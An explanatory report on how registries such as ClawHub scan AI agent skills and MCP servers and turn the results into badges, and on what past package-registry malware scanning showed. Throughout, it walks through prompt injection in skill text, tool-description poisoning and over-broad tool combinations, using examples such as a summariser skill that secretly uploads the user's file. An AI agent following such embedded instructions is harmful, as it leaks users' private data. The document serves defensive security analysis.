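# Do automated security badges catch the risks specific to AI agent extensions?

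## What are agent extensions, and which risks are specific to them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as opening files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. An agent extension is anything a third party publishes to give an agent new instructions or tools. Extensions come as skills, plugins and MCP servers, and people find them in registries, which are public catalogues like those for ordinary software packages. Some registries, including ClawHub and skills.sh, automatically scan their listings and show the result beside each one as a badge, such as "pass" or "scanned". ClawHub also shows download counts and stars.

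SkillsMP, a registry of skills, indexes more than four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). No user can read more than a tiny fraction of them, so users often rely on a badge instead. How useful the badge is depends on what can go wrong with an extension, which depends on what an agent does when it loads one.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

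A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions for a type of task, such as filling in PDF forms. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December.

Agents load skills in stages, according to Agent Skills, the standard's website. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md into its context, the text the model works from. It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed. Agent Skills' *Specification* limits the description to 1,024 characters but does not restrict the format of the instructions, so authors can write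 whatever helps the agent. An experimental field also lets the author list pre-approved tools for the skill to use.

A skill's scripts can run without entering the model's context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill with a Python script that extracts form fields. Claude can run the script without loading either it or the PDF into context. This saves time and makes the result repeatable, but it also means that a skill can bring in code that neither the user nor the model has looked at.

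An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. The application that contains the agent connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and input specification. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool with a one-line description about getting current weather for a location and a single input, a city name or zip code. The model decides whether to call the tool based on the description and the user's request. If it does, the server runs the tool's code and returns the result, which the model also reads. The list of tools may change over time.

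Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine, while others run remotely and the user supplies only an address. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted over 16,000 publicly available servers by August 2025, most of them built by community developers. They also noted that once a user has configured a local server, most host applications start it at every launch without asking.

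A plugin packages several of these together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can contain skills, MCP servers, definitions of subordinate agents, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. An enabled plugin is active in every session, even when the user does not need it. The names and descriptions of skills that Claude can invoke on its own stay in the model's context on every turn. Anthropic says that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you," meaning with the user's permissions.

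Unless the user or the host application confines them, a script in a skill runs with the agent's privileges, and a local MCP server runs with those of the application that started it. These privileges often include access to the user's files, network connection and stored passwords. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and requires applications to obtain the user's consent before calling one, though it states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Even when users consent, what a skill does may differ from what they approved, a mismatch that *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "consent gap". The paper's example is a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers showed that a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run ransomware.

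### How text can do harm without code

An ordinary software package, such as one from npm (the main registry for JavaScript), carries some of the same danger, because its code also runs with the user's permissions and gets little vetting. The package's manual may mislead a person who reads it, but reading it does not trigger any action. A skill, however, works through its documentation, which the agent reads in order to act on it.

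The reason is that a language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely, because a database can keep commands and data apart. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give or want. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text. The model may follow it. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit what a model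 can do if an attack succeeds.

Malicious instructions are harder to spot in a skill than in a CV. A CV has no reason to contain commands to the software that reads it, so any command there is suspect. A skill consists of commands, so a reviewer has to judge whether each one serves the skill's stated purpose.

Suppose someone publishes a skill called File Summariser. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to open the file the user names, write a one-page summary, and send a copy of the file to an outside address. An agent that follows these steps will produce a good summary and leak the file, using only its ordinary abilities to read a document and make a web request. The folder contains no script, so an antivirus program would find nothing to recognise. Yang and colleagues use a similar case, a spreadsheet summariser whose last step uploads the data under the pretext of validation, to illustrate what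 they call the instruction channel. They contrast it with the code channel, in which the attacker puts the harmful behaviour into a script.

The same third step would be acceptable in a skill named Send to Archive, if the address belonged to the user's own archive. It is harmful in File Summariser because the user did not ask for it and the description does not mention it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose relates to the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works, and that inspecting the code alone cannot settle this. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, the organisation behind ClawHub, so this is a registry's own view of what its scanners have to judge.

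### Three risks and where they arise

File Summariser is an example of prompt injection in skill text. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool description. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, credits the term to the security company Invariant Labs. For example, a calculator tool's description might explain how to add two numbers and then direct the model to copy the user's private notes into one of the inputs. The calculator's code may still be correct. The model processes the description while deciding what to do, so the text can affect its behaviour before any tool runs and may lead it to use a different tool. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested text that a tool returns after it is called, which is why *MCPTox* treats poisoned descriptions as a separate problem.

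Capability escalation means that an extension holds or gains more power than its stated purpose needs. For example, a unit converter with permission to read every file on the disk has too much power, even if it never opens one. The excess can come from the installation settings. Zhao and colleagues describe launch instructions that give a server far more access to the user's system than it needs, and that users copy without understanding. Excess power can also come from access tokens, which let a server into an online account. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns against tokens that grant full access from the start, because anyone who steals one gets that access too. It recommends starting with minimal access and adding more when a task requires it.

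Extensions that are each reasonable alone can also give an agent too much power when combined. Suppose one tool fetches web pages, another reads the user's notes and a third sends email. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions on a web page, collect the notes and email them out. Examining each tool separately would not reveal this problem. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) analyses public MCP servers for such combinations, sorting tools by whether they can take in outside content, collect private data or disclose it.

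Koc and colleagues separate the places where such risks arise into layers:

| Layer | What it includes | In the case of File Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Instructions, scripts and other contents of the extension | The sentence about sending a copy |
| Tools | The tools and MCP servers the agent can reach, their descriptions, and the data that can flow through them | Whether the agent has any means of sending a file out |
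| Running behaviour | What the agent does when it carries out the task | Whether it sends the file on this occasion |

A scan of the files can find a suspicious sentence without showing whether it would have any effect. Some models would refuse to follow it, and some applications would ask the user first. The files can also look harmless when the agent's behaviour does not. None of the scanners that Koc and colleagues compared fully observes behaviour at runtime.

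### Malicious and vulnerable extensions

File Summariser is malicious because its author meant to take the file. An extension can also be dangerous because its developer was careless, for example by asking for too many permissions or writing a tool that passes a stranger's input straight to the command line. Such an extension is vulnerable, meaning that it does no harm by itself but an attacker can exploit it.

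It is hard to tell from a skill's files whether its creator meant harm, and published figures differ enormously depending on whether they try to judge intent. Liu and colleagues examined 31,132 skills and reported at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of them. The term covered deliberate attacks, insecure code and patterns that were dangerous but not necessarily either, such as overly broad file access, because their detector could not reliably tell these apart. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, which the researchers acknowledged partly reflects what such tools are for.

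*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) used a much stricter test. It selected 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills and ran them to see how they behaved. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two authors independently reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate programs with sensitive jobs, such as password managers. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 and confirmed only 95.

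The two kinds of danger also differ in frequency among MCP servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported 377 vulnerable servers in one registry, mcp.so, but only six suspicious tool descriptions. Four of the six were demonstrations, and the other two could lead a model to confuse one tool with another.

Some malicious skills in registries use attacks that are not specific to agents. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories and found that 607 (86.3%) required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. This often led to conventional malware, such as a program that steals passwords. The percentage reflects a few large campaigns more than the range of possible attacks, since only 193 skills remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. A scanner could do well against this collection by recognising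 familiar malware and still be poor at judging a case like File Summariser.

### Measuring a scanner's mistakes

Researchers test a scanner by running it on extensions they have already labelled harmful or harmless and counting the results. The figures below are invented and describe a scanner tested on 1,000 skills.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
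| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful skills that the scanner flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful skills that it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are harmful, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A scanner can therefore catch most harmful skills even when most of its warnings are about harmless ones. A scanner that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so recall means little without the false-positive rate.

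All four numbers depend on how the researchers label the skills. Suppose that 30 of the 95 flagged "harmless" skills have dangerously broad permissions but no malicious author, and that no unflagged skill has the same fault. If the researchers count those 30 as harmful, the same scanner's recall rises to 70 of 80, or 87.5%, and its precision to about 52%. Yang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by sorting skills according to intent and harm. They label a skill malicious if its intent is malicious and suspicious if its intent is unclear. A skill with legitimate intent is risky if its behaviour could cause damage and benign otherwise. The team leaves the risky and suspicious skills out of its tests because the scanners do not explicitly distinguish those categories. This gives cleaner error rates for deliberate attacks, but does not measure how well a scanner detects excessive permissions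 in an honestly written extension.

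## How does a registry turn a scan into a badge?

ClawHub is the easiest registry to study because its operator has described the scanning process in detail and published much of the code. The registry serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, where it can run commands, change files and make network requests.

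### Why ClawHub began scanning skills

In February 2026 the security company Koi exposed ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 that were malicious, about 12%. It later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew, according to Koc and colleagues. The attacks included fake installation steps, disguised commands, and programs that stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

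OpenClaw responded by letting signed-in users report suspicious skills, The Hacker News reported, and by partnering with VirusTotal the same month. According to OpenClaw's description of the new scan, ClawHub packed each skill into a ZIP file and computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. If VirusTotal had already analysed a file with that hash, ClawHub used the existing result. Otherwise it uploaded the package to VirusTotal, where Code Insight, a tool based on Google's Gemini model, read the skill, starting with SKILL.md, and summarised what the skill did.

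If Code Insight classified a skill as benign, ClawHub approved it without requiring human review. ClawHub put warnings on skills classified as suspicious and blocked downloads of those classified as malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

In the same announcement, OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet". It said a skill that tells an agent in plain language to do something malicious "won't trigger a virus signature", and a carefully written prompt injection won't appear in a threat database. Code Insight could in principle do better, because it looked for instructions that might push an agent into unsafe behaviour. OpenClaw still warned users that a clean scan did not make a skill safe, and advised them to check what permissions the skill requested.

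### What each of ClawHub's scanners reads

By June 2026 ClawHub was using its own static scanner and SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, as well as VirusTotal. By September it had added AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the registry's guide to its labels. The late November version of the guide no longer lists VirusTotal among the results on a skill's audit page.

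| Scanner | What it reads | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static scanner | Patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords, dangerous commands and untrusted download sources | Whether the skill's purpose justifies them |
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, which about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services compare with known threats | Excessive authority, undisclosed behaviour and what the instructions are meant to achieve |
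| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared permissions and other files, using fixed rules and a language model | Text in images, compiled or encrypted code, and behaviour when the skill runs |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Instructions and code, which a language-model agent opens and searches | Compiled Python files |

ClawHub works around the last of these gaps by rejecting any skill that contains compiled Python.

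File Summariser, the skill that sends a copy of the user's file to an outside address, contains nothing an antivirus engine would recognise. A static rule might detect the address but could not determine whether the user wanted the file sent there. SkillSpector has a better chance of catching the skill. It covers 64 patterns, using fixed rules and a language model that checks for prompt injection and for differences between what a skill declares and what it does. But Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector instructs the model not to report patterns assigned to the fixed rules, so an attack of that kind can go unreported if the rule fails to match it.

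A language model that reads a skill to judge it is also exposed to prompt injection, because the skill's author controls part of what the model reads. *SkillSpector*, NVIDIA's public documentation for its scanner, says the model's prompt includes protections against this, and warns that the scanner may miss patterns in languages other than English.

### How ClawHub combines the results

ClawHub gives the scanners' results to another language model rather than adding them up or taking a vote. The model writes a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw calls this system ClawScan. According to OpenClaw, the model also receives the skill's metadata, its moderation history and information about its origin. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 99.6% of the verdicts for the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues analysed.

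ClawScan checks whether a skill's powers are disclosed, fit its purpose and make sense for its stated use. This check is well suited to separating File Summariser from Send to Archive, the skill that sends the same file to the user's own archive, whereas a fixed rule would treat the two alike. The scanners supply evidence for this review, and neither SkillSpector nor AI-Infra-Guard can block a skill by itself. ClawScan can also rate a skill malicious without a warning from VirusTotal, the static scanner or SkillSpector, as it did for 50 of the 206 skills it rated malicious.

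The drawback is that the verdict depends on one model. Koc and colleagues do not treat the verdicts as ground truth, and they warn that a different model or configuration could change what counts as clean or suspicious. OpenClaw has published the process as a tool, *ClawScan* (2026), with a configuration that matches ClawHub's, so that outsiders can check it.

Users see a status on the skill's page:

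| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings before installing; the skill may still be legitimate |
| Warn | The audit found a high-impact concern or warning signal |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audits have not finished |
| Error | The audit could not finish |

ClawHub also shows a risk level of low, medium or high next to the status, which describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts to the user's account might show Review and medium risk even if no one suspects its author of malice. By separating the two marks, ClawHub avoids treating every powerful skill as a bad one. Pass therefore refers to visible issues in the submitted files, and OpenClaw tells users that it does not replace their own judgment.

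ClawHub may also hide a skill's listing or hold back a publisher's future releases while it investigates a severe finding, and it can lift the hold if the finding proves mistaken. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains how publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and submit a new version.

### What other registries use

The registry skills.sh, run by the web company Vercel, shows security audits from three companies: Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. All three analyse skills on their own servers. Snyk publishes the program that submits a skill, but the analysis runs in its cloud. Yang and colleagues therefore could not examine how these scanners reach their decisions and left them out of their tests. Users of skills.sh see three separate verdicts instead of ClawHub's single combined one, but they have less opportunity to find out how those verdicts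 were reached.

SkillMD, a smaller registry in the same survey, uses SkillSpector, Cisco's skill-scanner, and a simple scanner of its own. SkillMD's scanner reports four kinds of capability but doesn't rate their severity and has no rule for when to block a skill.

SkillsMP and skills.rest had no scanner when Yang and colleagues surveyed them in autumn 2026, so the lack of a warning on either registry meant only that the registry had not scanned the skill. Because authors can offer the same skill through several registries, it may have a badge on one and none on another.

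### How a scanner reaches its own verdict

A scanner's report lists findings, each of which describes one suspected problem, such as an instruction to send a file to an outside address, and usually has a severity of low, medium, high or critical. Scanners differ in how they turn these findings into a recommendation, so to compare them, Yang and colleagues decided which result from each scanner would count as blocking a skill. A registry such as ClawHub may interpret the same output differently.

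Cisco's **skill-scanner** blocks a skill if any finding is high or critical. It uses fixed rules to detect dangerous patterns and trace how data moves through shell and Python scripts. It can also put the skill's contents into a single prompt and use a language model to find more problems, leaving out any content that exceeds the scanner's size limits. The model can add findings or raise the severity of existing ones, but it cannot remove a finding that came from the rules, so a mistaken high-severity match blocks a harmless skill even if the model identifies the mistake. Medium findings do not block a skill, however many there are.

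SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, scores a skill by adding up points for each finding. A critical finding is worth 50, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, SkillSpector multiplies the total by 1.3. It recommends "safe" for scores up to 20, "caution" from 21 to 50 and "do not install" above 50. When the language model is switched on, it reviews the findings before scoring and discards any it does not confirm with a confidence of at least 0.6.

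Because of the multiplier, the same findings score lower in a skill that consists only of text. Two high findings give 50 points, which means caution. With a script in the folder, they give 65 points, and the recommendation becomes "do not install". However, File Summariser can leak a file without a script.

The badge also depends on how the scanner rates the severity of each finding. SkillSpector rates a request for access beyond a skill's stated function as low, so a skill with no other finding scores 5 and counts as safe. It gives a high rating to code that uses a capability the skill has not declared.

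These points only approximate the scanner's actual scores. In a sample report in NVIDIA's documentation, a skill with a script and two high-severity findings scores 78, while the published points would give it 65. In a sample in the ClawScan documentation, a skill with a script, one high-severity finding and one medium-severity finding scores 31, while the points would give it 45.5. In both cases, the two scores lead to the same recommendation.

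Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language-model agent in three stages. The agent first explores the skill's files. It then compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the implementation and records possible problems. Finally, it reviews those problems and removes duplicates and any it considers false alarms. The score starts at 100, and the scanner subtracts a penalty for each remaining problem.

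AI-Infra-Guard gives a score but no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues set their own cut-off and counted a skill as blocked if it scored 60 or less. One high or critical finding is enough to bring a skill down to that range, as are two medium findings, but one medium finding is not. A high finding must therefore lower the score by at least 40 points, and a medium finding by at least 20 but less than 40.

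Suppose AI-Infra-Guard flags the sentence in File Summariser about sending a copy of the file. If it rates the problem as high, the skill is blocked. If it rates it as medium, the skill passes unless the scanner finds a second medium problem, such as overly broad file access. If the review stage classifies sending the file as a normal part of the task, the finding is removed and the score returns to 100.

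The table applies the three rules to the same sets of findings, assuming that no finding is dismissed in review. The SkillSpector scores use NVIDIA's published points.

| Findings | skill-scanner | SkillSpector, no script | SkillSpector, with script | AI-Infra-Guard, cut-off of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medium | Not blocked | 10, safe | 13, safe | Not blocked |
| Two medium | Not blocked | 20, safe | 26, caution | Blocked |
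| Six medium | Not blocked | 60, do not install | 78, do not install | Blocked |
| One high | Blocked | 25, caution | 32.5, caution | Blocked |
| Two high | Blocked | 50, caution | 65, do not install | Blocked |

The scanners could therefore report the same problems in a skill, with the same severity, and still give it different results. In practice, their findings and severity ratings also differ. Severity can depend on a fine distinction. SkillSpector's list rates instructions to send the agent's context to an outside party as high, but sending data to an external address as medium.

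NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* advises people who publish skills to hold back any release with a high or critical finding until the author fixes the problem or someone formally accepts it. This is stricter than the score, because one high finding is enough to hold back a skill whose score would only warrant caution.

### What a single mark leaves out

Koc and colleagues describe a skill called granola that copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the login session of a program already on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100, in the "do not install" range, while ClawHub's verdict was "clean". Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the skill is open about what it does and the high score reflects the access the user accepts. Someone who sees only the word "clean" does not learn about that access. ClawHub's separate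 risk level can preserve part of this information, but not the reason for the rating.

A "suspicious" verdict can mean very different things. ClawHub gave it to a skill with 173 SkillSpector findings, and also to a genuine Roku television controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer that could receive commands in ways its author had not properly disclosed. A "malicious" verdict does not always mean that a skill attacks the person who installs it. ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser tool openly promoted as a way to get past websites' bot checks.

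The badge also doesn't show how confident the reviewer was. In March 2026, ClawHub judged a skill for checking configuration files to be benign, but ClawHub's *Config Security Scanner* (2026) shows that the model had only medium confidence and advised users to resolve inconsistencies in the version number and documentation before trusting the skill. In the dataset Koc and colleagues studied, ClawScan reported medium confidence in 12.5% of its verdicts and low in 0.4%.

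A reassuring scan result sometimes doesn't cover the risk the user is concerned about. ClawHub's audit page for *Openclaw Skill Scanner*, a skill that scans other skills before installing them, reported that all 65 antivirus vendors had flagged the skill as clean. The page also listed three medium findings from SkillSpector and warned that the skill might go ahead with an installation when its own scan failed. The antivirus result was no evidence about that fault, which was in the skill's design.

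Missing data can also look reassuring. When ClawHub still displayed VirusTotal's results, it wrote "No VirusTotal findings" if it had no vendor counts to summarise, according to the June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. A user could easily think the antivirus engines had checked the skill and found nothing.

Other information is lost before it reaches the registry. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard detected instructions in a financial analysis skill that would bias company valuations, but classified them as a compliance matter outside its scope and did not count them against the skill in its final report. A user who saw only the score could not tell this scan from one that had found nothing. ClawHub's audit pages let users read the findings behind a status, but they cannot show findings that a scanner has dropped, and ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of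 the public summary.

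## What did malware scanning in package registries already show?

Attackers were publishing malware in software registries long before skills existed. A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs with one command, and npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) let almost anyone publish one. Researchers have spent years collecting malicious packages and testing scanners on them, measuring what scanning catches and how much work it creates.

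### What malicious packages look like

In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) identified 469 malicious packages. Registries delete malware once someone reports it, so the team searched mirrors and archives for copies. They recovered 174, published between November 2015 and November 2019, and analysed the code by hand. In 56% of the packages, the harmful code ran during installation. In 61%, the attacker used typosquatting, which means imitating the name of an existing package, typically by changing a single character. About half (49%) contained disguised code. Most (90%) belonged to a group of packages that shared code or depended on one another.

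These packages stayed online for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. Detection can still be slow. In October 2026, Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* described a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) gathered 4,669 malicious code files, including 2,035 PyPI packages, for *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*. Of the 1,335 packages whose behaviour they examined, 59% ran system commands and 49% stole information. Only 8% used obfuscation (code deliberately made hard to read), a far smaller share than in Ohm and colleagues' mostly npm collection. Most of the packages were crude. In 43% of the malicious package files, more than nine-tenths of the code was malicious, so the attacker had added little useful code around it.

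Deleting a malicious package from PyPI did not remove it from the mirrors that copy the registry. Of 861 malicious packages with download records, 72% kept being downloaded after discovery for longer than they had been online before it.

### The traces that scanners look for

Package scanners mostly search for signs of such attacks: scripts that run on installation, obfuscated code, and web addresses embedded in the files. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. Of the malicious versions, 72% abused installation scripts. Two of the scanner GuardDog's 22 rules, those for installation scripts and suspicious links, produced over 90% of its detections.

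Honest developers leave the same traces. Common build tools run installation scripts, and many developers compress their code, which makes it unreadable too. The function that starts a build script can also give an attacker control of the computer. Guo and colleagues call this the gap between capability (what the code can do) and intent (what its author wants it to do). Some supposed warning signs were actually more common in harmless packages, including the words associated with dangerous operations that SAP, a machine-learning scanner, counted.

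Traces also go out of date. One version of SAP caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The newer malware was simpler, with less obfuscation and fewer system calls, and looked more like ordinary code.

Scanners also miss attacks in parts of a package they don't analyse. In 21% of the malicious versions, the whole attack was in the installation commands, and none of the JavaScript files contained malicious code. A scanner that analyses only code files would miss these attacks, however good its rules are.

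### Why administrators demand almost no false alarms

PyPI introduced its own malware checks in 2020, and its administrators disabled them two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and an academic security researcher to find out why such checks were so hard to use. Their study, *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, later appeared as *Bad Snakes*. The sample was small, but fewer than ten people worked directly on malware scanning at PyPI.

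The interviewees said an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week responding to malware reports. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. If each alert takes a minute to check, checking the real malware alone would take the full 20 minutes.

The number of false alarms is the number of harmless uploads multiplied by the false-positive rate. PyPI's 20,000 weekly releases come to about 2,857 a day, nearly all of them harmless:

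| False-positive rate | False alarms | Review time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 429 a day | About 7 hours a day |
| 1% | 29 a day | About half an hour a day |
| 0.1% | 20 a week | 20 minutes a week |
| 0.01% | 2 a week | 2 minutes a week |
| 0.001% | 1 every five weeks | 1 minute every five weeks |

The administrators considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high. It would add two minutes of work a week, and they had no time left after dealing with the real malware. Vu and colleagues concluded that a scanner checking packages after publication should have a false-positive rate of at most 0.001%. A scanner that holds back releases until they pass should have an even lower rate, and developers would need a way to appeal.

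All three scanners the researchers tested flagged many harmless packages. The test set contained 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular harmless ones and 986 harmless ones chosen at random. The lowest false-positive rate, 14.9%, came from PyPI's own checks when they read only the installation files of the randomly chosen packages. When the scanners read every Python file, they flagged 85% to 91% of the malicious packages, but also 94% to 97% of the popular harmless ones. One scanner raised 124,267 alerts for a single popular package.

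Guo and colleagues found similar problems when they tested scanners on 1,556 malicious and 549 harmless PyPI packages. Bandit4Mal, which looks for suspicious patterns in code, flagged 86% of the harmless packages. VirusTotal, the service ClawHub later adopted, missed 54% of the malicious ones, which the researchers attributed to its reliance on signatures of known malware.

PyPI therefore relied on outside security companies and independent researchers to scan the registry, sort through the false alarms and report what they found. They could tolerate many more false alarms than the administrators could because a discovery brought them publicity.

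A newer scanner comes much closer to the administrators' standard. *MalGuard* (2025) tested its scanner on all 64,348 packages collected from PyPI's uploads between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The scanner flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. The 31 false alarms, mostly test demos, amount to less than one a day and a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, which is still about five times the rate the administrators had rejected. Reviewers checked only the flagged packages, so the test does not show how much malware the scanner missed.

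### How the demand for few false alarms lowers recall

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence before flagging a package, but this also lets through malicious packages that leave little evidence. Vu and colleagues raised the number of alerts needed to flag a package. By the time the false-positive rate had fallen substantially, the scanners were missing most of the malware.

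The npm comparison shows the same trade-off across different designs. The false-positive rates below follow from the published results, and the last column applies them to PyPI's 2,857 releases a day.

| Scanner | How it decides | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static version | Flags any use of a sensitive function | 98.7% | 85.5% | 2,444 |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% | 42 |
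| GuardDog | Rules trace data from sensitive sources to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% | 70 |
| SAP, random forest version | A statistical model looks for patterns learned from past malware | 66.3% | 0.07% | 2 |
| GENIE | Strict queries require several pieces of evidence | 46.1% | 0.1% | 3 |

IntelGuard has the best overall balance, but reviewing its false alarms would take 42 minutes a day, and an administrator has only 20 minutes a week. Only SAP and GENIE come near that limit, but SAP misses about a third of the malware and GENIE misses over half. These time estimates are probably too high for typical uploads, because Guo and colleagues used popular packages, which are larger and trigger more false alarms. The scanners' ranking would matter more to a registry than the exact times.

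PyPI's administrators knowingly accepted low recall. They told Vu and colleagues that a skilled attacker could always get past an automated check, and that many malicious packages had almost no real downloads. They wanted a scanner to catch frequent, low-effort attacks so they could work on other security measures. A scanner that misses half of all malware can still be useful for that, but a user who reads "no malware found" as a judgment on a particular package needs one that misses far less.

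Using a language model does not remove the trade-off by itself. Guo and colleagues rebuilt another scanner, SocketAI, from its published description and ran it on the same model as IntelGuard, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI's recall was 44%, against IntelGuard's 94%. SocketAI prompted the model to judge the code from its own knowledge and then challenge its first conclusion, which led the model to withdraw many correct detections. IntelGuard gave the model similar examples of known malware and prompted it to check whether the code's behaviour matched the package's stated purpose. The label "LLM-based" is therefore a poor guide to how much malware a scanner will miss.

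### What carries over to agent extensions

Skill registries have the same problem of volume. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, a net gain of about 349 a day. A scanner with a 15% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 52 new listings a day, not counting updates to existing skills. ClawHub has a language model write the verdicts, so volunteers' reading time no longer limits the number of alerts. But a false alarm still puts a warning on an honest publisher's skill, which gives a registry that wants to keep its publishers the same reason to loosen its rules.

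The problem of imitation carries over from package registries too, because people find extensions by name. Voice assistants had this problem before AI agents did. Koc and colleagues cite a study of over 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa that found weak vetting and few limits on what publishers could call their skills. Other researchers found that attackers could exploit speech-recognition errors to send users to the wrong skill. Comparing names can catch some imitations whatever the extension contains, so this part of package scanning should work equally well for skills and MCP servers.

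Attackers can also take over an extension that people already trust. In 2018, someone asked the developer of event-stream, an npm package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, to hand over maintenance. The developer agreed, and the new maintainer added code to steal cryptocurrency. In August 2026, attackers compromised GitHub accounts behind popular libraries such as Keyv and Cacheable in an attack that infected over 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

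Such takeovers are rarer than newly created malware but reach far more people. Researchers at the data company Databricks examined roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Compromised legitimate packages made up 7% of them but over 99% of the recorded download exposure, EconoTimes reported in *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. A scanner that missed all the compromised packages but caught the rest would have a recall of 93%, yet address less than 1% of the exposure. Recall figures for skills have the same weakness when they count a skill with no users the same as one with thousands.

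### What build provenance proves

Since 2023, npm has offered build provenance as a partial defence against such takeovers. According to GitHub (2023), npm's owner, this signed record verifiably links a package to its source code and build instructions. In *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023), GitHub explained that attackers seldom alter the public source code and more often steal a developer's login details to publish a malicious version directly to the registry.

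To create the record, the developer has a cloud service build the package from the source code. The service sends a signed statement about the build to Sigstore, a public signing service, which issues a certificate that goes to the registry with the package. A public log makes later tampering detectable. A thief who has only the developer's npm password can still upload a package, but cannot produce a record linking it to the genuine source and build. Neither can an impostor with a similarly named package. The record protects users only if someone checks that it exists and names the expected source.

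npm's *Generating provenance statements* states that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code.

On 11 May 2026, attackers exploited weaknesses in the automated build system of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and ran their own code inside its release process. They published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected.

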